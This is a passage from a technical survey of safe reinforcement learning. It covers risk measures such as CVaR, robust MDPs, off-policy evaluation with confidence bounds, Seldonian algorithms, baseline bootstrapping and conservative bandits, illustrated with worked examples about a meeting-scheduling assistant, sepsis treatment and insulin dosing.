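The best b is the reward at the edge of the worst fraction α, and the second term subtracts the average shortfall below it. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. CVaR does not depend on outcomes outside the worst fraction, so several policies may tie for the best CVaR. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives an algorithm that picks the one with the highest average reward. Spectral risk measures avoid the sharp cut-off by giving worse outcomes more weight. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) applies them to systems that learn in use and to systems that learn from recorded data.

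García and Fernández recommend requiring a minimum average reward when people already have a reasonably good policy and want to improve it by exploring. Since the averages aren't known exactly, the usual form requires the new policy to meet the minimum with a stated probability, and methods exist to check this before release and during a trial. A policy that introduces a new kind of harm can still pass if it gains enough elsewhere to keep its average above the minimum.

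### One choice under six criteria

Suppose policy A gains 3 points in 98% of cases and loses 100 in the other 2%, while policy B always gains 0.5. A has the higher expected reward, at 0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 100 = 0.94, but its worst case is −100, compared with 0.5 for B.

For the CVaR over the worst 5% of cases, the loss fills two of the five percentage points and ordinary gains fill the other three:

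(0.02 × (−100) + 0.03 × 3) / 0.05 = −38.2.

The formula gives the same result with b = 3. B's CVaR is 0.5, so B is easily the better choice. B has the higher CVaR at every α below about 82%, so even a mildly risk-averse designer would choose it.

The other three criteria depend on where the designer sets the limit. A passes a 5% cap on the probability of the loss but fails a 1% cap. If each loss counts as 100 units of harm, A's expected harm is 2 units per decision, which is within a limit of 3 but over a limit of 1. If B is the baseline, A passes the test of being no worse, because 0.94 is more than 0.5.

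The designer also has to decide whether a "case" is a single decision or a user. For a user with 250 meetings, like the busiest in the Electric Elves project, A brings an average total of 235 points and B brings 125. About 24% of such users would suffer seven or more losses under A and end up worse off than with B. The worst-off 5% would average about −282 points, or −1.1 per meeting. This is much milder than the −38.2 for single decisions because good and bad meetings partly offset each other over seven months. Designers who care about the people who fare worst should therefore calculate CVaR over users rather than single decisions.

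### When the harm is missing from the data

These calculations assume that the designer knows A's true probabilities. Suppose instead that the system estimates them from records of 50 past uses of A. The chance that none of those uses produced the loss is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. In that case, every recorded result is a gain of 3, so the estimated average, worst case and CVaR at every α are all 3. No degree of risk aversion helps, because the estimated distribution contains no risk.

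Errors in the other direction are common too. There is about a 26% chance that the loss appears at least twice in the 50 records, which makes A look worse than B even on average. A user with only 20 records has a 67% chance of having seen no loss.

García and Fernández describe the same difficulty with the cap on error states in an earlier paper, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012). They note that a system that learns the probability of an error state from experience has to visit error states repeatedly before it can avoid them. They mention car collisions, helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies, which nobody wants to repeat just to estimate how likely they are.

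Rigter separates the two problems. *Outcome risk*, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is the variation that remains even if one knows all the probabilities exactly, such as A's 2% chance of a loss. *Model uncertainty*, or epistemic uncertainty, is ignorance of the probabilities themselves, and more data reduces it. CVaR deals with outcome risk, but when applied to a single estimated model, it doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

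CVaR also relies on the small share of records in the worst fraction, α, so errors there matter more. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, studied a system that learns from people's comparisons, up to C of which an adversary has reversed. Their upper limit on regret over K rounds, using CVaR instead of the average, has one part that grows with √(K/α) and another that grows with C/α. Going from the plain average (α = 1) to the worst 5% (α = 0.05) multiplies the first part by about 4.5 and the second, which comes from the reversed comparisons, by 20.

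Ni and Lai's method gives less weight to comparisons in areas where the system knows little, because a false answer would do the most damage there. It sets each weight before the answer arrives. In experiments with four kinds of attack, this weighting consistently reduced regret compared with equal weights. The method requires a known upper limit on the number of reversed answers, which few designers of a real system would have.

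### Planning for the worst plausible model

Robust Markov decision processes deal with model uncertainty directly. An ordinary MDP requires exact transition probabilities, which Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call a restrictive assumption. A robust MDP replaces them with an *uncertainty set*, a collection of possible models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the mathematics, describes this as the set of all plausible transition probabilities, for example those consistent with a historical dataset. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) traces the approach to work by Nilim and El Ghaoui and by Iyengar, both published in 2005. The system then solves

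maximise over policies π: the minimum, over models P in the set, of E[R] under π and P.

In the example, an outcome that has not appeared in 50 cases could still have a probability of up to 5.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that probability, A's average is 3 − 0.058 × 103, or about −3.0, so a robust planner chooses B even though the records contain only gains from A. The upper limit falls as cases without a loss accumulate, and after 122 of them A's lowest plausible average rises above 0.5.

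The benefit of this approach is that a robust policy is guaranteed to achieve at least its calculated value in every model in the set, as *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) explains. If the set contains the true model with 95% probability, the guarantee holds with at least that probability. But the guarantee accounts for a loss only if someone has included that loss among the possible outcomes. A set that only varies the probabilities of recorded events would not include the cancellation of a director's meeting if that had never happened before.

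Robust planning doesn't replace CVaR either, because it still uses an average within each model. Once the data establish that A's loss has a probability of 2%, a robust planner will choose A for its average of 0.94, despite the loss to the unlucky users. Rigter considers using the average natural when the same policy runs many times and the fluctuations even out. For other situations, he proposes calculating CVaR over both sources of uncertainty together. The system estimates how likely each model is, updates those estimates with experience, and plans for the worst fraction of outcomes across all the models.

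The two ideas are mathematically close. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved that the CVaR over the worst fraction α equals the average outcome under the most harmful change to the model's probabilities, if no course of events may become more than 1/α times as likely. At α = 5%, the limit is 20 times. For policy A, the most harmful change raises the chance of the loss from 2% to 40%, which gives an average of 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × 3 = −38.2, as before. CVaR protects against some errors in the model, including large underestimates of a known danger, but not against a danger missing from the model, because a probability of zero stays at zero when multiplied by 20.

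### The cost of pessimism

Many researchers think planning for the worst case is too cautious. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Mihatsch and Neuneier, 2002) calls the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive". García and Fernández cite a test by Gaskett in a simulated world with cliffs, where Heger's worst-case method was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Rigter similarly objects that robust planning may give up performance in the vast majority of cases to improve it in a very unlikely one.

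The objection is stronger for a system that learns in use, because if pessimism makes it avoid A for lack of evidence, it can't collect the evidence that would remove the pessimism. Suppose A's loss was only a theoretical possibility and A always gains 3. A user who stays with B for 250 meetings then misses 625 points, and the system cannot find out. García and Fernández add that adjusting the values of actions for risk hides their true long-term worth.

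There are several replies, and the most persuasive ones accept part of the objection. One is to let the planner assume the worst only to a limited extent. Suppose the data can't settle whether a user misses a message 10% or 20% of the time. A planner that uses 20% at each of five steps will calculate that five misses in a row are 32 times as likely as they would be at 10%. Chow and colleagues point out that limiting this increase over the whole sequence is much less conservative than allowing the worst at every step. If the limit were a factor of 20, the planner could not use 20% at all five steps.

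Another approach is to compare regrets. Rigter studies *minimax regret*, which chooses the policy whose largest regret across all plausible models is as small as possible. In the example, the regret from choosing B is at most 2.5 points per decision, which occurs if A's loss never happens. After 50 clean cases, the regret from choosing A could still be about 3.5 points, so B remains the better choice. After 61 clean cases, A becomes the better choice, whereas ordinary robust planning would not switch to A until 122. Minimax regret is attractive because it treats a missed benefit as a loss like any other, but that is also a reason not to use it where the possible harm is irreversible.

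Pessimism can also fade as evidence accumulates. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates CVaR over possible models, weighted by their plausibility given the data. The resulting gap from the true model shrinks roughly with the inverse square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data roughly halves it. But the observations have to concern the action in question, and a system that avoids the action doesn't make any, so they must come from another source, such as old records, answers from users or small trials.

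Ni and Lai avoid this problem by combining pessimism about outcomes with optimism about the model. Their system plans with the most favourable reward estimate that fits the data, so it keeps trying promising actions until there is enough evidence against them. This makes sense if the aim is to learn quickly, but the people the system serves bear the consequences of its wrong guesses and may not have agreed to that.

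The right amount of pessimism depends on the harm. If the system needlessly refuses to move a meeting, the user loses a few minutes and can see the mistake and complain. When the possible harm is severe and permanent, experimenting on the user is justified only if the benefits missed by not experimenting would be very large.

### Choosing a criterion

Severity, reversibility and who bears the loss narrow the choice considerably, if the designer takes them in roughly this order.

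1. **List the bad outcomes and ask the people affected which of them no benefit could make up for.** These need a ban or a cap on their probability. The cap should cover the whole period of use, because small probabilities add up. A 1% chance per decision becomes a 92% chance of at least one occurrence over 250 independent decisions. To keep the total below 1%, the chance per decision must be about 1 in 25,000.

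2. **For the remaining outcomes, find out how quickly someone would notice and what it would take to undo them.** Weld and Etzioni observe that most actions in software can be undone, and expected reward is usually good enough for these, provided it includes the trouble of undoing them. Reversibility can expire, however. A user can reinstate a cancelled meeting a minute later, but perhaps not once the director has filled the slot. Repeated small harms, like Friday's five-minute delays, also need a cap on their total.

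3. **Work out who loses when the system is wrong.** If the same person makes the gains and suffers the losses over many decisions, an average treats that person fairly well. If a minority suffers most of the losses, CVaR over users is better. If the losses fall on outsiders, such as the other people at a meeting, they need a separate cost limit. Rigter discusses an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but seriously harms a few. He suggests that it might be better still to let each patient choose, and a designer can do the same by letting users set their own limits where only they bear the risk.

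4. **Check whether the data can show that the system meets the limit.** To establish with 95% confidence that a harm has a probability below 1%, one needs 299 independent cases without it. For a limit of 1 in 25,000, one needs about 75,000. At the Elves' rate of nearly 700 meetings in seven months, the evidence would take more than 60 years to collect, so the designers would have to forbid the action outright, leave it to a person or keep the baseline policy for that decision.

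## Testing a new policy on recorded data before release

A limit on risk is useful only if someone can check a new policy against it, preferably before the policy reaches any users. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data recorded under another policy, usually the baseline, to estimate how a new policy would perform without exposing anyone to its mistakes. But the data contain only the results of the old policy's actions, and the new policy would often have acted differently.

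### Reweighting old decisions

The standard method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to the recorded decisions that the new policy would make more often. Suppose an office assistant either delays a meeting or asks its user what to do. The old policy chose at random, delaying with probability 0.1 and asking with probability 0.9. The new policy would delay with probability 0.8 and ask with probability 0.2. The calculation has three steps:

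1. For each record, divide the new policy's probability of the recorded action by the old policy's. The result is the record's weight, which is 0.8/0.1 = 8 for a delay and 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 for a question.
2. Multiply each recorded reward by its weight.
3. Average the results over all the records.

If 100 records contain 10 delays with an average reward of 0.9 and 90 questions with an average reward of 0.5, the estimate for the new policy is

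(10 × 8 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.22 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.82.

The old policy averaged 0.54 on the same records.

The method works because the old policy's probabilities cancel out. If the old policy takes an action with probability p and the new one with probability q, that action contributes p × (q/p) × reward = q × reward to the average, which is what it would contribute under the new policy. The estimate is unbiased if the old policy has some chance of taking each action the new one might take. A decision tree like Friday's gives only one action for each situation, so its records contain no information about the alternatives.

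### Why long sequences are hard to evaluate

For a sequence of decisions, the weight is the product of the weights at each step. Ten delays in a row would have a weight of 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion. The new policy would produce such a run about 11% of the time, but the old policy would produce one only once in ten billion sequences.

A million recorded sequences would almost certainly include none of the kind that makes up 11% of what the new policy does, so the estimate would leave out that 11%. If one did turn up, with a total reward of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, it would add more than 1,000 to the average. The estimate is still unbiased, but only because rare estimates far above 1 balance the usual low ones.

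One remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that this weighted version is biased but can vary much less. It also keeps the estimate within the range of the rewards. But in the example, the single run of ten delays would make up more than 99% of the estimate, so the designer would learn little more from a million records than how one sequence turned out.

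*Doubly robust* estimators start from a model's prediction of the rewards and use the weights only to correct the model's errors. For a single step, each record contributes

predicted reward under the new policy + weight × (recorded reward − predicted reward for that action).

If the predictions are accurate to within 0.1, a weight of 8 changes a record's contribution by at most 0.8. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) tested the doubly robust method on Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car has to get up a steep hill. It led to much larger improvements than plain importance sampling, mainly because policies that differed much from the old one could not pass the test under plain importance sampling.

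### The acceptance test

An estimate of 0.82 against 0.54 is not enough to justify a release, because it might be due to luck. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turns importance sampling into a test that a new policy has to pass. The algorithm uses a fifth of the records to find a single candidate policy and the rest to calculate a lower confidence bound, a value that the candidate's true average exceeds with a stated probability. If the bound is at least as high as the baseline, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the old policy stays in use.

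As with the double estimator, errors in the second set of records did not influence the choice, so they don't favour the chosen candidate.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the simplest lower bound. If n independent values lie between 0 and B, the probability that their average exceeds the true mean by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²/B²). Setting this equal to the accepted error rate δ and solving for t gives the amount to subtract from the estimate:

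t = B × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With rewards from 0 to 1 and weights of up to 8, B is 8. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and t is about 0.44 for 500 test cases and 0.10 for 10,000. The assistant's new policy would fail with 500 cases (0.82 − 0.44 = 0.38) and pass with 10,000. It needs about 1,220 test cases to pass, or 1,530 records including the fifth used for the search. Collecting those records at the Elves' rate would take more than 15 months. For sequences of ten steps, B is about a billion, and reducing t to 0.10 would take about 1.7 × 10²⁰ sequences.

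Hoeffding's bound is this conservative because it depends on the largest possible value, however rarely that value occurs. Thomas and colleagues use three other bounds. The first, from their companion paper *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), caps very large weighted rewards. Capping can only lower the average, so the lower bound remains valid. The second is Student's t-test, which assumes the average follows a normal distribution. The third, the bootstrap, estimates uncertainty by resampling the data 2,000 times.

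If rewards in the assistant example are always 0 or 1, a bound based on the normal distribution needs only about 180 test cases instead of 1,220. But with few cases and occasional large weights, the normal distribution can be a poor approximation, and the true error rate may be higher than δ. The researchers call a test that relies on this kind of assumption "semi-safe".

In their Mountain Car experiment, they found improvements with the capped bound from 900 recorded attempts, and from 400 when they restricted the search to policies fairly close to the old one. With the bootstrap, they needed as few as 50. They also simulated a system for choosing advertisements, using data from a large company. The tests wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time on Mountain Car, well below the permitted 5%, and never in the advertising simulation, although that result comes from only ten runs.

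*Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) derives tighter upper and lower bounds for single-step decisions from a hypothetical betting game. To test whether the policy's true value could be as low as v, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, record by record, that the weighted rewards will average more than v. If the true value is v, the bets are fair, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most one in twenty. Reaching 20 units therefore rules out v at 95% confidence. The width of the interval depends on how much the weighted rewards vary, so a large but rare weight widens it less than it would widen an interval from Hoeffding's bound.

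### Seldonian algorithms

The 2015 test protects users against a lower average reward, which is only one kind of harm. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended it to harms that the user of the algorithm defines. They call the resulting algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, which is positive if a solution is unacceptable, and an error rate δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

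P(g(solution returned) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the data sets that the algorithm might have received. There can be several such conditions, each with its own δ. If the algorithm cannot establish that a candidate meets them all, it again returns "no solution found".

Seldonian algorithms shift work from the user to the algorithm's designer. Someone who instead adds a penalty to the objective has to guess in advance how large it should be. In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Standard methods overestimated men's grades relative to women's by about 0.27 points. Adding a penalty for this difference left a gap of 0.26 points when its weight was 0.1 and 0.04 when its weight was 1. The Seldonian versions, with a stated limit of 0.05, left gaps of at most 0.03, but their predictions were slightly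 less accurate overall.

The experiment on insulin dosing is closer to the problem of a system that learns from one person. People with type 1 diabetes often use a calculator to decide how much insulin to inject before a meal:

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR.

Someone has to tune the numbers CF and CR for each patient. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, while too much can push it dangerously low and cause confusion, coma or death. Thomas and colleagues used a detailed simulator of human metabolism that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials before clinical testing. They simulated one adult eating three meals a day, of random sizes and at random times, and later repeated the experiment with ten adults.

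The algorithm compared several proposed ways of randomly choosing CF and CR. Each day therefore needed only one weight, for the values used that day, instead of a long product of weights. Because there were only a few proposals, the researchers tested each one on all the data instead of splitting it, and made each test stricter to compensate. The tests required that low blood sugar not become more common than under the current settings.

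Over 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that broke this condition, and it found improvements after one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward already included a penalty for it. With no failures in 200 trials, the true failure rate for a given amount of data could still be about 1.5%. The researchers stress that neither algorithm is ready for patients. The condition applies to an average, so a policy could meet it and still cause a dangerous episode on a particular day.

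### Copying the baseline where data are thin

A policy that fails the acceptance test may still be better than the baseline in most situations. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, describe a method that changes the baseline only where there are enough records. It works as follows:

1. Count how often each action appears in each state.
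2. For any action whose count is below a threshold N, copy the baseline's probability of taking it.
3. Estimate a model from the records, and give the remaining probability to the best of the well-recorded actions.

Suppose that in one situation the baseline asks the user 60% of the time, delays the meeting 35% of the time and cancels it 5% of the time. The 40 records of this situation contain 24 questions, 14 delays and 2 cancellations, and N is 10. The new policy still cancels 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, it either asks or delays, depending on which has the higher estimated value.

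Oddly, this means the new policy keeps cancelling at the old rate even if both recorded cancellations were disastrous. A variant lets the system lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but not raise it. This variant has no safety guarantee, but it performed better than the original in most of the experiments.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the original version falls short of the baseline by at most a margin that shrinks with the square root of N. This bound is very loose. Their first test used a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, where the total reward cannot exceed 1. At N = 20 and 95% confidence, their formula gives a margin of about 128 before subtracting the estimated improvement. Reducing it to 0.1 would require about 33 million records of each action in each square. The evidence for the method at practical thresholds therefore comes from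 experiments.

The grid experiments used 100,000 generated data sets and measured both the average result and the average of the worst 1%. The baseline scored 0.4, and the best possible policy scored 0.6. Ordinary learning from the records improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy, even with large data sets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice, and a lucky outcome made them look good. The variant of baseline bootstrapping stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs. A robust planner did worse than ordinary learning. It kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of moving it toward the goal.

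The method helps most when the baseline is already good. In randomly generated problems with a near-optimal baseline, only the two forms of baseline bootstrapping remained safe in the worst 1% of runs. With a poor baseline, ordinary learning was safe and performed better, while copying the baseline limited improvement when there was little data. In a simulated helicopter task that needed a neural network, ordinary learning performed considerably worse than the baseline on average. Baseline bootstrapping improved average performance at every threshold from 1 upwards, and improved the worst tenth of runs at thresholds of 8 or more.

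If the threshold is fixed at 10 records, 9 are treated as worthless and 10 as sufficient. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) instead limits how far the policy may change according to how uncertain the estimates are, and reports significantly better results. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) combines baseline bootstrapping with Seldonian limits on several kinds of reward. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) reduces the data needed by using known relations between the model's probabilities. For example, if a user's chance of replying is the same before every meeting, records from all meetings can help estimate it. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a shield, which blocks certain actions in advance.

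### Unrecorded causes

All these methods assume that the records include whatever influenced both the old decisions and their results. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and a treatment raises everyone's chance of survival by ten percentage points, from 85% to 95% in mild cases and from 40% to 50% in severe ones. Doctors treat 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones, but the records don't show how ill each patient was. Importance sampling then gives these results:

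| Policy | Estimated survival | True survival |
|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 76% | 62.5% |
| The doctors' current policy | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Always treat | 59% | 72.5% |

The order is reversed because most of the untreated patients were only mildly ill. The acceptance test doesn't catch the error, since "never treat", with an estimate of 76%, would pass even under Hoeffding's bound after about 830 test cases.

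*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) shows how such problems arise with real records. It uses data on 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, a policy had to choose one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The policy received a reward only at the end, positive if the patient survived and negative if not.

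The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively, and many had died, so minimal treatment, which doctors had rarely tried, looked better than the options with known poor results.

The standard evaluation methods could not reliably expose such mistakes. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received exactly the treatment that the learned policy would have chosen throughout, so the estimate ignored all the others. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. Plain importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. One weighted version ranked never treating anyone above all the other policies,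 because the untreated patients were at lower risk to begin with.

The learned policy also depended on how the researchers summarised each patient's condition. They grouped the measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated the process with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

They also criticise a simpler method from earlier medical studies, which plots mortality against the difference between the dose given and the dose the policy recommends. If patients whose doses matched the recommendation died least often, the policy seems good. But a random policy and a policy of never treating anyone produced the same kind of curve, largely because sicker patients receive higher doses.

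Gottesman and colleagues argue that hospitals should still evaluate policies on old records, because it would be unethical to ignore data that could improve patients' health. They recommend considering only treatments that doctors have used, staying close to current practice, checking how many patients the estimate depends on, and asking clinicians whether the data include everything that guides their decisions. They also suggest policies that give some probability to several treatments, because more of the records then contribute to the estimate.

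Some of these methods answer part of the critique. Baseline bootstrapping stays close to current practice wherever records are few, and the insulin experiment avoided long products by choosing settings once a day. Neither helps if doctors acted on unrecorded information. This problem is easier to avoid with an automated assistant than in a hospital, because the assistant's designers can record every input it used and the probability of every choice. They lose this advantage when users override its decisions for their own reasons.

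### Unknown probabilities, changed users and wrong labels

Importance sampling also needs the old policy's action probabilities, and people don't record the probabilities of their own actions. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), importance sampling cannot be used without these probabilities, and a model of the environment may be the only way to get a confidence interval. Other researchers estimate the missing probabilities from the data, but a small error in a small probability can change the importance weight a lot. If the true probability of an action is 0.1, an estimate from 50 records has a standard error of about 0.04, so a weight that should be 8 could easily come out between 5.6 and 14.

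Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, found that baseline bootstrapping loses little performance when it has to estimate the baseline, and proved that a safety guarantee still holds. The method is less sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities because it copies them rather than dividing by them. Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, constructed prediction intervals for a new policy's results that can be used when the old policy is unknown, but tested them only in simulations.

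A confidence bound accounts for bad luck in sampling but not for changes in the users. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if the process that produces the data changes, and mention that companies often retrain their advertising systems daily for this reason. Using only recent records helps but weakens the test. With one month of records instead of seven, the amount subtracted from the estimate is about 2.6 times as large.

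Wrong outcome labels can make the test either too strict or too lenient. If a random 20% of rewards in the assistant example are reversed, the gap between the two policies shrinks from 0.28 to 0.17, and the new policy needs about 3,400 test cases to pass Hoeffding's bound instead of 1,220. Random errors like these delay the release of a good policy without favouring a bad one.

Errors that depend on the action are more dangerous. Suppose delays actually succeed only 40% of the time, but half of the failures are recorded as successes because users don't bother to complain. Delays then appear to succeed 70% of the time. The new policy, which delays far more often, appears to score 0.66 against the baseline's 0.52. Its true score is 0.42 against 0.49, so with enough records the worse policy passes the test.

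### Repeated testing

A team that fails the test will usually revise the policy and try again, and each attempt has up to a δ chance of a false pass. Thomas and colleagues originally wrote that the chance of at least one false pass over k attempts was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. For 20 attempts at δ = 0.05, the correction raises the bound from 10% to 100%, which is no guarantee at all. If the attempts were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one would be about 64%.

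A team can prevent this by deciding in advance how many attempts to allow and dividing δ among them. With Hoeffding's bound, 20 attempts at δ = 0.0025 each require twice as many test cases as a single attempt at 0.05. That is much less data than the team would need if it collected a new test set for every attempt.

This correction is enough if the team chooses all the candidates before testing any of them. If it designs each one after seeing how the last one failed, the candidates gradually come to fit chance features of the test records. Thomas and colleagues accept some of this overfitting in the version of their algorithm they recommend for continued use. That version keeps old test records for later tests because a larger test set allows tighter bounds, and they expect the resulting bias to be small.

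*SNPL* (2025) lets an algorithm choose and test policies on the same data by correcting for the reuse. The algorithm adds random noise to each candidate's lower bound and to the passing threshold, so that no single record has much influence on which candidates remain. It then widens the confidence bounds to account for the remaining influence. It picks the candidate with the highest estimated value among those whose corrected bounds meet every safety condition, or returns the baseline if none do.

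## Trying new actions on live users within a loss limit

Old records show only the results of actions the old policy took, so they aren't enough to determine the value of an untried action. The system eventually has to try the action on a user to find out.

The simplest way to try new actions is to act at random now and then. If Friday had picked one of four actions (ask, wait, delay or cancel) at random for a tenth of the nearly 700 meetings that the Elves monitored, it would have cancelled about 17 of them to learn what happened. The people who lost those meetings would have gained little, because most of the benefit of what it learned would go to later users. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem in which a system can't explore because it might lose too much, but has to explore to do well in the long run. They mention dialogue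 systems and educational games, whose designers may feel that trying out inferior strategies does more harm than good.

### A budget for experiments

In a *bandit problem*, a system picks one of several actions in each round and sees the reward of that action only. Wu and colleagues make one of the actions the baseline, with an average reward of μ₀, and require that after every round t

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t.

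Here α is the share of the baseline's reward that the operator is willing to lose. The paper's fictional company cannot afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time, so its α is 0.1.

The system's budget for experiments is the amount by which the total exceeds the requirement. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round and α is 0.1. The requirement rises by 0.45 per round, so each baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried action may earn nothing, which would use up 0.45, so the system needs nine baseline rounds before its first trial. If α is 0.01, each baseline round adds only 0.005 and a trial may use up 0.495, so the system needs 99 rounds. In general, it needs (1 − α)/α baseline rounds, whatever the baseline earns.

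The researchers' algorithm, Conservative UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), applies this rule in four steps:

1. For each action, calculate a range that probably contains its true average reward.
2. Pick the action with the highest upper limit, since it might be the best.
3. Add up the lower limits for this action and all the actions taken so far, using the known average for baseline rounds. If the total meets the requirement, take the action.
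4. Otherwise, use the baseline for this round.

As long as all the ranges are correct, the total never falls below the limit. The designer chooses the probability that they are all correct, for example 95%.

The algorithm only slowly increases how often it can try a good new action. Suppose the only alternative succeeds 60% of the time and its measured average stays at 0.6. With the simplest range in the paper, adapted to yes-or-no results at 95% confidence, its lower limit rises above 0 after 16 trials. Until then, the algorithm treats every trial as a total loss and offsets each with nine baseline rounds. One of the busiest Elves users would have had just under 40 trials in 250 meetings. With α at 0.01, the same user would have had two.

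Companies often use an A/B test instead, which gives the new version to a fixed share of users. If 10% of users get it, the expected loss stays within 10% even if the new version earns nothing. But the share stays at 10% even when the results are good, and Wu and colleagues note that the test may take too long if the two versions are close in value.

### What the limit costs

Without the limit, an algorithm of this type has regret of at most order √(nKL) over n rounds, where K is the number of alternatives and L grows logarithmically with n. Wu and colleagues prove that Conservative UCB adds at most a term of order KL/(αμ₀) to this regret. This is much better than the obvious method of using only the baseline until the budget covers any loss that later learning could cause. That method multiplies the √(nKL) term by about 1/(αμ₀), which in the example is 20 when α is 0.1 and 200 when α is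 0.01.

In the example with one alternative, Conservative UCB would use the baseline for a total of about 290 rounds with α at 0.1, and about 4,700 with α at 0.01. Each of those rounds earns 0.1 less than the better action would, so the total loss is about 29 points in the first case and 470 in the second. After that, the system can use the new action every time. A website with heavy traffic may get through 4,700 rounds in a few minutes. At the Elves' rate of about 100 meetings a month for the whole office, they would take almost four years.

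Wu and colleagues prove that any algorithm that keeps to the limit has, in the worst case, extra regret of at least the order of K/(αμ₀), even if the operator checks the limit only once, at the end. The extra regret is smaller when the baseline is nearly the best action and most alternatives are clearly worse, because the algorithm soon drops those alternatives and loses little by playing the baseline.

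Checking the limit less often makes early exploration easier. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, an earlier algorithm that met the limit only in the final round had lower regret, but it broke the limit in the early rounds. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) tests a version that checks the budget at set times and finds that the budget can fall below zero between checks. Early losses are the most likely to make people stop using a system, so operators have good reason to enforce the limit in every round.

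The calculation also holds only if no action can earn less than 0. If cancelling a meeting with the division director lost 100 points, the rule would still let the system try it after 2,009 baseline rounds. Harms that no benefit can make up for need a ban or a separate cap, as should already be clear from the choice of risk criterion.

The budget is harder to calculate when decisions affect later situations. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that using the baseline policy may not add to the budget immediately in such cases. For example, an assistant that moves three meetings to Friday and returns to its baseline policy on Thursday can still perform badly on Friday because of those meetings.

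### Learning from one person's trial for another

Conservative UCB treats every round alike, but an action may suit one user and annoy another. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each combination of situation and action by d features, such as the user's workload or the length of a delay. It assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, with the same unknown weights for everyone. A trial on one user therefore gives information about other users and other actions.

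The algorithm keeps a set of weights that fit the results so far. It finds the action that would be best under the most favourable weights in the set, then checks the loss limit under the least favourable. If the total reward might fall below (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned in the same situations, it uses the baseline instead.

Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the reward lost to caution is then a constant that doesn't grow with time. But their formula allows that constant to be very large. With a dozen features, a baseline reward of 0.5 and α at 0.1, it permits millions of baseline rounds. The real number may be far smaller, but an operator can't rely on that in advance. The result also assumes that the weighted sum describes people well. If a user dislikes long delays only when the director is present, and no feature records that combination, the system may be confident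 in a wrong estimate.

### Losses that fall on one person

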